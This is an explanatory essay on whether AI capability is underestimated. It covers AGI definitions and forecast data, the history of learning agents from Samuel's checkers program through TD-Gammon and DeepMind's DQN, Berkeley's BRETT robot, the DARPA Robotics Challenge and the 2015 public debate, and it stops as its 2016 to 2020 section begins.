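# Is advanced AI being underestimated? Learning agents, computing power and the timing of general capability

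## The question, and what was believed before 2013

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people use intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding a way across a cluttered room. Since the 1950s, its researchers have also predicted when they would reach a larger goal, a machine with the breadth of a human mind, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). General capability is a plainer term for the same thing, and means the ability to do most or all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. The first predicted dates passed with no such machine in sight, and researchers grew wary of giving new ones. From 2013 on, programs that learned from experience began to do things that few people had expected so soon, and a different worry took hold, that people had grown too used to discounting claims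 about AI and now expected too little of it.

People still make both complaints. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes today's AI tools as "often underestimated or overhyped" and attributes this to the lack of a clear way to measure them. Part of the problem is that people can underestimate more than one thing about AI.

### Four ways to underestimate AI

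A person can misjudge what AI systems can do now, how fast they are improving, when general capability will arrive, or how much it will change the world. It is possible to be wrong about one of these and right about another, though people often argue as if they stood or fell together. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 may have a poor idea of what current ones can do and still hold a sensible date for AGI. A software engineer who tries every new model on release knows what current systems can do, but may still misjudge the pace by assuming that next year will add about as much as last year did. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a 1963 passage in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the engineer's mistake. Shannon wrote that people extend the past along a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially,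 so prophecies are more often too conservative than too bold.

Predicting when AGI will first exist is also different from predicting when AI will have major effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when products use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps vary in length. American manufacturing as a whole saw the productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after the first factories adopted it, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Somebody who is right that AGI is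 far off can still be badly wrong about the years before it, because a system well short of general capability could be dangerous in, say, computer security.

So it matters which of the four a piece of evidence bears on. A robot learning to fold a shirt is direct evidence about present ability. It is evidence about pace only when compared with earlier robots, and about the date of AGI only if we also have a view of how much remains to be done, which is usually the point in dispute.

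The pace of growth is commonly measured by doubling time, the period in which a quantity grows to twice its size. If the quantity starts at *x*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has reached *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). In *How fast could robot production scale up*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten. If both rates held, humanoid production would catch up in about three years, at roughly a million robots a year each. Someone who knew only the 2025 totals, and not the doubling times, would not expect this. But the rates may not hold, since few things keep doubling at a steady rate for long.

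Forecasts of dates are usually given as medians. One forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and a group's median comes from combining its members' forecasts. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, asks when somebody will announce the first "general AI system". In 2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave a combined median of November 2030. The middle half of their probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which is less than three years before the median and almost six years after it. Another quarter of the probability fell after October 2036. Quoting only "2030" leaves out most of this information. A median also isn't necessarily wrong if its date passes without the event, because that should happen half the time if forecasters are well calibrated.

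### What counts as general capability

The date also depends on what the machine has to do. Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later writers narrowed or widened his definition, and they differ most on whether the machine needs a body.

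*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It excludes motor skill and touch because it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The paper divides cognition into ten parts, following a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and weights them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% on this scale, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. Both score zero on storing new long-term memories.

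For comparison, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task, including plumbing and nursing, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the second date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so a good part of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

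Metaculus allows a cleaner comparison, because its two questions share a platform and many of the same forecasters. The easier question is about a "weakly general" system, a single program that can pass a conversation test, a reading test and a mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game, all on a screen. The median forecast for that was September 2027. The harder question had a median of November 2030 and requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. This physical task must account for some of the three-year gap, but not all of it, because the harder question also requires programming skill and a longer, more adversarial conversation test.

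The earliest date proposed for general AI has already passed. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models (programs trained to predict and produce text) have general intelligence if individual humans do. They point out that no person knows everything or never errs, so we should not require this of a machine. Nor do they think intelligence requires physical ability. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, their example is Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it. Others object that a definition confined to cognitive tasks isn't general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to a definition that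 seems to exclude locomotion, and *Physical AI* (2026) sets out a separate goal, "physical AGI", for a system that can act across different tasks, surroundings and robot bodies without being redesigned for each task.

The Hawking example seems right about what intelligence is. It is less useful for judging what a machine could do in an economy where much of the work involves picking things up. A date for AGI is meaningful only with a definition, since different definitions could put it last year or in the next century.

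### Predictions that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate in economics, told an audience that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He said that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Neither had happened by 1967, and the chess prediction took forty years to come true.

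Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would come in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

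Muehlhauser, who looked up the originals of many such forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that later writers had made some of them sound wilder than they were. The best known is Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face service and in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. Another popular example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many other errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

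Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50. From about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. At a 1984 panel, AI researchers warned that inflated hopes could end in an "AI winter".

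In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of the day, which manipulated symbols according to rules that programmers had written. Muehlhauser judges the attack largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to computers programmed in that style, and left open what other kinds of programs could do.

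### Counting the old forecasts

Anecdotes like these are easy to cherry-pick. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this by using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which the predictor thought human-level AI was 50% likely if one was given, and the median expert's estimate if the source was a group.

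The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. There was more of a pattern in how far away people thought AI was. The predicted wait was 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. They also tested the popular jibe that AI researchers expect the machine to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of its end.

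The headline result was that experts did no differently from anyone else, and it rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The column they had apparently used recorded *how* a person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. An AI researcher who argued from a model went in with the non-experts, and a few people, among them the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, sat in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed about the error. Armstrong then recounted the dates by the predictor's occupation:

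| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on very small numbers, but the groups do appear to differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most hopeful. After the correction, the forecasts are still widely scattered, and every group except the last still tends to favor dates about twenty years away. The sample is also weak evidence of what most researchers thought, because Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a closely related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, one tight-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews.

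A count of failed predictions is also a poor guide to whether AI is being underestimated, because until a machine exists, a predicted date for it can only be proved wrong by being too early. A 1970 prediction that human-level AI would take 500 years could not have been counted as a failure in 2012, however wrong it may prove to be. The study gives good reason to distrust any single confident date, but no reason to add thirty years to it.

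### Learned games and a hand-built champion

The early researchers were so hopeful partly because of chess. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed the principles behind great chess would turn out to be the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. On that view, a champion chess program would be most of the way to a mind. Whether that was true depended on how the program acquired its skill, which a much simpler game helps to explain.

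A learning agent is a program that chooses actions in some environment and improves from the results. In noughts and crosses, the environment is the board and the opponent, and an action is placing a mark. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent did, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move based on what it observes, which here is the current board. Reinforcement learning is training in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

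One way to do it is to keep, for every position *s*, an estimate *V*(*s*) of the reward to come. The policy is to make the move that leads to the highest estimate, with a random move now and then so that the agent tries new things. After each turn the agent shifts the estimate for the position it left a little towards the estimate for the position it reached, *s*′:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

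The small number α sets the size of the step. With α at 0.1, the rating of a position rises from 0.5 to 0.53 if it leads to a position rated 0.8. When the game ends, the actual reward replaces *V*(*s*′), so over many games, wins and losses change the ratings of earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening moves. The agent can train against a copy of itself, which is called self-play.

Noughts and crosses has fewer than 20,000 arrangements of marks, so a computer can store an estimate of how good each one is. Checkers has around 5 × 10²⁰ positions. An agent will never meet most of them, so it must judge a new position by its similarity to positions it has seen. Generalisation is success in situations that differ from those in training. An agent that beats a new opponent at checkers has generalised a little, while one that could use its checkers experience to play chess would have generalised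 a lot.

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned along these lines. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. Then it looked several moves ahead and adjusted the weights to bring its first score closer to the one the look-ahead produced. One copy of the program learned while playing against another whose weights stayed fixed. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight to ten hours of play the program was better at checkers than he was, which contradicted the idea that a computer can do only as well as its programmer. It never reached the level of the best players, and it learned only how much weight to give the features Samuel had chosen.

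In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, left more of the work to the program. TD-Gammon played backgammon with a neural network, a web of simple adjustable units that turned a description of the board into an estimate of who would win. It trained by self-play with essentially the update above, except that each step changed the strengths of the network's connections instead of one entry in a table. The earliest version was given only the raw position of the pieces, and after some 300,000 games it was about as good as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from human experts' moves. Later versions added hand-made features, a short look-ahead and up to 1.5 million training games, and played nearly as well as the best players in the world. TD-Gammon's play led professionals to change how they played certain opening rolls.

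Yet the machine that the public remembers is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. It typically examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and scored them on about 8,000 features, most of which its engineers had defined and weighted by hand. Grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. This hand-coding worked, but the chess knowledge it produced was useless for anything else. Deep Blue reached Simon's milestone thirty years late and was hardly any closer to a general mind.

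Of the three, TD-Gammon looks the most important now, because its method did not depend on knowing much about backgammon. In the 1990s, though, an observer could reasonably have dismissed it as a curiosity. Attempts to repeat its success in chess and Go produced much weaker players, and backgammon may have been a lucky case, because the dice lead to varied positions even if the agent does not explore.

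### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that the reasoning people find hard proved easier to mechanise than the seeing and moving they do without thinking. Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is fairly easy to get a computer to do as well as an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess against Kasparov but could not pick up the pieces, so one of its engineers sat at the board and moved them.

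In 1961 Shannon listed long numerical calculations among the tasks that are easy for computers, and pattern recognition, judgement and insight among those that are unusually hard. Simon similarly thought people would keep the jobs that involved rough surroundings. The robots of the time supported both views. *Life* had told its readers that Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could travel about the moon for months, but according to a later history that Muehlhauser cites, it could barely manage a straight corridor.

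Moravec's explanation was that animals have been refining sight and movement through evolution for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and only seems difficult because we are not yet good at it. On this account, a person catching a ball does an enormous amount of computing without being aware of it. Moravec estimated how much, and used the estimate to predict when human-level machines would arrive. A more practical explanation, which doesn't depend on the evolutionary one, is that a programmer can ask a grandmaster why a bishop belongs on a certain square and write down the answer, but can't do the same for sight or touch because nobody can say how they recognise a cup from behind or how hard they grip an egg.

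That is why learned physical skill came to seem an important test. Hand-coding had produced a chess champion, but it was of little use to a robot in an untidy kitchen, where the light changes and no two cups stand in the same place. To cope there, a robot would almost certainly have to learn and to generalise from what it had learned. A method that could do this from raw camera images might well work on many other problems.

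Using the paradox to predict the date of AGI requires some care. It describes what was hard when people wrote the rules themselves, and the order of difficulty could change if learning turned out to work as well on images as on backgammon. The paradox also matters much more under some definitions of AGI than others. On Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed scale, a machine could score 100% without being able to tie a shoelace.

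## 2013 to 2015: One program learns dozens of Atari games, and a robot learns to use its hands

After Tesauro's TD-Gammon, many researchers came to believe that its learning method worked for little besides backgammon. Theory had also shown that a neural network trained on its own estimates could make them grow without limit. In December 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, tried the method again. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) started from TD-Gammon and asked what two decades of advances in hardware and neural networks would add.

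DeepMind's program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible joystick actions. The researchers did not label which coloured blocks were balls, bats or enemies. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, and in February 2015 *Nature* published a paper on a later version that played 49 games.

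### From pixels to a joystick move

An Atari picture has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. DQN reduces this to a grey square of 84 × 84 pixels and stacks the last four pictures together, because a single still doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The first layers of the network are convolutional, which means they pass small learned filters over the image to pick out local patterns. Later layers combine these patterns, and the last layer gives one number for each of the game's 4 to 18 joystick actions.

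Each number estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The policy is to take the action with the highest number. During training, the agent instead chooses every action at random at the very beginning, and one in ten at random after the first million frames.

A program that plays noughts and crosses can rate positions, because it knows which position each move leads to. DQN has no such knowledge of what the next screen will look like, so it rates actions instead. It writes *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the value of action *a* in situation *s*, and corrects that estimate with a method from 1989 called Q-learning:

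*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward that followed the action, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The sum *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the target, and α again sets how far the estimate moves towards it.

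Suppose in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the network rates "left" at 2.0 and "right" at 2.4. The agent goes right and the ball breaks a brick, for a reward of 1. On the next screen, the higher of the two ratings is 2.0. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8, which is 0.4 above the old rating. With α at 0.1, the rating of "right" rises from 2.4 to 2.44.

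As in TD-Gammon, each update adjusts the network's connections, here to shrink the squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. The adjustment also changes the ratings of similar-looking screens, which creates the danger of runaway estimates. Raising one screen's rating tends to raise the next screen's rating too, so the target moves away as the estimate approaches it.

DQN dealt with this in two ways. Experience replay stores each step (the situation, the action, the reward and what came next) in a memory of the most recent million frames, and trains the network on small batches drawn from it at random. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and an agent that favours moving left will mostly see the left of the screen. Random batches break up these runs of similar frames, and the network can learn from the same experience several times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's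 own account of the work, reports that performance fell severely without replay. The 2015 version also added a target network, a frozen copy of the main network, to supply the *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) in the target. The program replaces this copy with the current network at regular intervals.

The maximum in the formula also tends to make the estimates too high. If several actions are equally good but their estimates contain random errors, the maximum picks the action with the highest error. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that for *m* equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the overestimate averages (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1), or 0.6 with 4 actions and 0.89 with 18. They found that DQN also overestimated values in real games, sometimes vastly, and that its scores dropped when the overestimates began. Their solution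 was to have the current network choose the best next action and the frozen copy estimate its value. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two separate sets of estimates and beat the 2015 method on 47 of 57 games.

### Forty-nine games and one professional tester

The "one program" that learned the Atari games was a single learning method. For the *Nature* paper, DeepMind used the same network design, learning procedure and settings for all 49 games, but trained a separate network from scratch for each. A network that had learned one game could not play another well.

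DeepMind compared each of them with a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice per game. A score of 0 on its scale means play no better than random, and 100 means the tester's level:

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

DQN beat earlier learning programs in 43 of the 49 games. In 29, it scored more than 75% of the human tester's score, the threshold DeepMind set for performance comparable to a person's. News reports tended to leave out this threshold. Borenstein (2015), in the Associated Press story *HAL wins*, wrote that DQN did better than humans in 29 games. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it outscored the tester in 47% of the games, or 23.

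The same formula, applied to the average scores in the 2013 paper, shows how uneven the performance was:

| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN (2013) | DQN on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10 |
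| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6 |

DQN did best where a quick reaction earns points almost at once. Mnih and colleagues attributed its weakness at the last three games to the need for long-term strategy. An average across games would hide this difference, because a score of 560 at Breakout would offset many scores of 6. The human scores are also somewhat doubtful, since the "expert" lost at Pong, which suggests little practice. The 2015 version, which trained on 200 million frames per game instead of 10 million, did succeed at Space Invaders, one of the three weak games.

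Some of the strategies the program learned surprised its makers. In Breakout, it dug a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it learned to stay alive by keeping just below the surface, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's AI could probably beat you at Atari*.

### Thirty-eight days of practice against two hours

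At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames come to about 924 hours of play, or 38 days without a break. That is almost 500 times as much practice as the tester had, and the program then reused each frame about eight more times through replay. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a critique by cognitive scientists, used this gap in sample efficiency as its main example.

The critique's test case was Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. After 924 hours of play, DQN reached less than 10% of the tester's score. Two of the critique's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, practised for 15 to 20 minutes at most, and did about as well as the tester or better. They suggest that people quickly work out what the objects are and what the goal is, then plan towards it. DQN had to rely on the points that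 Frostbite awards for each floe. Without those, it would have had to build a whole igloo by accident before it could learn that doing so earned a reward.

The comparison somewhat favors the human. A person starts Frostbite after decades of seeing things move, fall and collide, and the tester had probably played some of the 49 games before. DQN had to learn to see as well as to play, and had to start over for every game. Because the 500-fold gap partly reflects this difference in experience, we can't use it to measure how much better the human learning method is. We can use it to estimate how much time or money it would take to train the program where practice is slow or expensive.

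By 2016, improved versions had raised the low Frostbite score to 83% and then 96% of the tester's score, although they still needed hundreds of hours of play. *Learning to Play in a Day* (2016) describes a change to the training method that gave scores comparable to those of van Hasselt and colleagues' version with 10 million frames instead of 200 million. Ten million frames is still about 46 hours of play per game.

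Montezuma's Revenge took longer. The player explores an underground maze and scores nothing until reaching a key, which takes a long run of well-timed climbs and jumps. An agent that explores by pressing buttons at random will hardly ever reach it. If reaching the key took ten particular choices in a row from 18 actions, random play would manage it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real odds are better, but as long as *r* is always zero, the update has no reward to pass back to earlier screens.

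Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got around this by starting the agent at points that human players had already reached. People thus supplied the exploration, and the agent scored substantially better. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind's Agent57 succeeded at all 57 games of the standard set in 2020, using an extra controller that adjusted how it learned each game.

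### A robot that learned from camera to motor

Nobody would want to pay for a robot to practise for 38 days on every task, and a robot's surroundings can't be reset with a button as a game can. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine, Finn and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to train a network for a real robot with minutes of practice instead of weeks.

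The robot was a PR2, a two-armed machine made by Willow Garage. Its Berkeley owners called it BRETT, for Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks (Campus Technology, *UC Berkeley Develops 'Deep Learning' for Robot*, 2015). Roboticists usually divided such work into stages, with one program to locate the object, another to plan the movement, and a hand-designed controller to drive the motors. Levine and colleagues trained a single network to do the whole job. The network took in a camera image and the positions and speeds of the arm's joints twenty times a second, and each time put out a turning force for each of seven joints.

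The network had about 92,000 adjustable numbers, against roughly 1.5 million in DQN. After three convolutional layers, another layer reduced each of 32 filter outputs to the coordinates of the place in the image where that filter responded most. The rest of the network therefore worked with 32 points, such as the edge of a bottle or the tip of the gripper. This kept the position information that networks for recognising objects often discard.

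Even a network of this size was too large to train by plain trial and error on a real arm. The method that made it possible, guided policy search, gave the hard part to simpler learners that could cheat. During training the robot usually held the target, say the bottle, in its left gripper, so the computer knew exactly where it was. For each of several bottle positions, the robot learned a separate simple controller:

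*u* = *Kx* + *k* + noise

Here *x* is the full state, including the bottle's position, and *u* is the set of motor forces. *K* and *k* are numbers that the program fits separately for each moment of the movement. After a few trials, the program estimated how forces changed the state near the path the arm had just taken, and used the estimate to improve the controller. It changed the controller only slightly each time, because the estimate holds only near that path.

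The network then learned to copy the controllers, using the camera image in place of the bottle's position. This is supervised learning, training on examples with known right answers, and it needs far less practice than reinforcement learning. Copying alone would not have been enough, because a small mistake takes the arm somewhere the controllers never went. The network has no example to follow there, so its errors accumulate. The program therefore alternated between training the network to match the controllers and adjusting the controllers to complete the task while staying close to what the network could do. Formally, it minimised the expected cost of the controllers' movements, subject to the condition that the controllers and the network choose the same actions.

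Levine and colleagues tested four tasks and measured how often the robot succeeded:

| Task | Positions used in training | New positions | Clutter or a changed scene | Vision trained separately (training positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Put a block in a shape-sorting cube | 96% | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 91% | 87% | 78% | 62% |
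| Screw a cap on a bottle | 89% | 83% | 63% | 56% |

The last column shows results for a network whose vision layers were trained only to locate the object and then kept fixed. A more conventional system, which passed an explicit estimate of the object's position to the controls, never got the block into the cube. Its estimate was accurate to about a centimetre, but the task had a tolerance of only a few millimetres. Training vision and control together evidently let the robot learn to see what the task required. There were few trials, though. The 83% for the bottle cap at new positions means 10 successes in 12.

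Each task took 156 to 288 five-second attempts. Training took three to four hours in total, most of it computation, and the attempts themselves took only about 15 minutes. An earlier version, which had no camera and had to be told where things were, learned skills such as stacking toy bricks in about ten minutes.

People still had to supply a lot. They wrote the measure of success for each task, mostly the distance between points on the hand and their target positions, with a bonus for spinning the wrist in the bottle task. They made sure the object's position was known during training, and covered the left arm with cloth so that the network couldn't use it as a clue. The first layer of filters came from a network already trained to recognise photographs. The robot needed a new policy for each task. The new positions used to test it lay within the 10 to 20 centimetre range over which the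 target had varied in training. The robot often failed when the background was very different or an object was in front of the target.

Science Times' *A New Contender in Trial And Error* (2015) quotes Pieter Abbeel, who led the Berkeley group, as saying that robots were a long way from cleaning a house or sorting laundry, but that five to ten years might bring significant advances. His forecast turned out well, since learned policies were folding laundry by 2024. Levine and colleagues had also proposed training on several robots in different places to deal with unfamiliar backgrounds, and later robot-learning work went in that direction.

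### The robots that fell over

In June 2015, a few weeks after BRETT made the news, 23 teams brought robots to California for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had set up the contest after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Each robot had one hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door and cutting a hole in a wall with a drill. The robots carried their own power, and the organisers interfered with the radio link to their operators.

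The team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million first prize. Most viewers remember the falls. NPR counted dozens in *DARPA Challenge Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015). Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had used in practice. Another team's robot misjudged the ground by four centimetres and fell at the edge of the rough terrain. No robot used the handrail on the stairs.

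Engineers had designed most of these movements by hand and tested them for months in copies of the course. Atkeson and colleagues blamed the robots' failures first on operator errors and software bugs, not on a lack of learning. All of the top six teams made serious operator errors, because people were steering the robots much of the time, and several teams had bugs that extensive testing had missed. BRETT coped with a target that moved by several centimetres, the sort of variation that upset the contest robots, but it stood at a bench and never had to keep its balance. It might have done no better than they did with an unfamiliar drill in an unfamiliar room.

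The falls also obscured a good deal of progress. At the trials in December 2013, where the robots had safety tethers to catch them, only three of 16 teams earned more than half the points. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that ten of 23 teams did so at the much harder finals. Yet Popular Science ran an article titled *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, and one video compilation of falls had 1.4 million views within a month. Someone who followed robotics through that video would have underestimated the field, just as a reader of the Associated Press could have overestimated DQN.

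### The argument of 2015

The results came out during a public quarrel about AI. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told Borenstein that most people didn't understand how far AI had come, and that this was just the beginning. Emma Brunskill of Carnegie Mellon University said DQN brought general-purpose agents closer, because nobody had customised it for a game. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was moving, and that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. The ten years have now passed, but he didn't say what would count as seriously dangerous, so the prediction can't be checked.

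The two results support Thrun's complaint about present ability fairly well. DQN and BRETT learned from raw images with quite different methods, so TD-Gammon's success no longer seemed peculiar to backgammon. BRETT also learned the kind of skills that Moravec had found so hard to program. Musk's claim about speed had much less support. The increase from seven games to 49 in fourteen months came largely from running a similar method for longer and on more games.

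Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, was more modest about DQN than some of his admirers were. He called it the first rung of the ladder and said that in some ways it wasn't as smart as a toddler, because it couldn't carry experience from one situation to another or grasp abstract concepts. He hoped a scaled-up system might one day plan a trip to Europe and book the flights and hotels. Agents can now do this, but they were developed from language models, with reinforcement learning added later.

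The best-known reply to the alarm came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but working on it now wasn't productive. Ng was talking about AI that turns evil, though people often repeat his remark as a forecast for human-level AI. When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in 40 years, he gave no date. He said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

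His reason was much like the cognitive scientists' objection to DQN. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was right that the programs learned inefficiently, and language models still need far more text than a child does. But they now translate very well, so needing so much data turned out to be less of a barrier than he thought. It is arguable whether they count as "significantly different algorithms", because their network design is new but they use the same basic method as DQN of adjusting connections to reduce an error.

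The Mars comparison is weaker as an argument about what to work on. A Martian colony would take generations to fill up, so people would have plenty of time to notice the problem. On Frostbite, learning programs improved from a tenth of the tester's score to nearly matching it in about a year. One game proves little about AI in general, but such fast improvement is a reason not to count on a long warning. The comparison also assumes that AI must be close to human level before it can do serious harm.

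Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA contest, was a more careful sceptic. Player.One's *Google DeepMind Atari Demo Is Impressive But AI Doesn't Scare DARPA Roboticist* quotes him on a "tremendous gap" between what machines could do and what people feared, though he accepted that the fears might one day be legitimate. He said a robot could by then tell a soda bottle from a pair of glasses but didn't know what either was for. Similarly, BRETT could screw a cap onto a bottle without understanding why the bottle needed one. Today's models that combine vision and language can easily explain what the cap is for.

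A commentary in The Conversation, published the same week as the *Nature* paper, argued that deep learning seemed good at things people do without much thought, such as recognising a cat or playing an arcade game. It was much less clear, the commentary said, that deep learning would be any good at high-level reasoning, such as proving difficult mathematical theorems. This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2015, when the successes were all in perception and quick reactions, but it was wrong. Deep learning systems were proving new theorems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

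## 2016 to 2020: Self-play, simulated training and the first detailed expert forecasts

Go is an old Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround the most territory. A strong player recognises promising shapes at a glance, much as DQN recognised a Breakout screen, and also works out long sequences of moves and replies. In 2015, deep learning was good at the first skill but seemed bad at the second, and DQN had no way to plan moves ahead.

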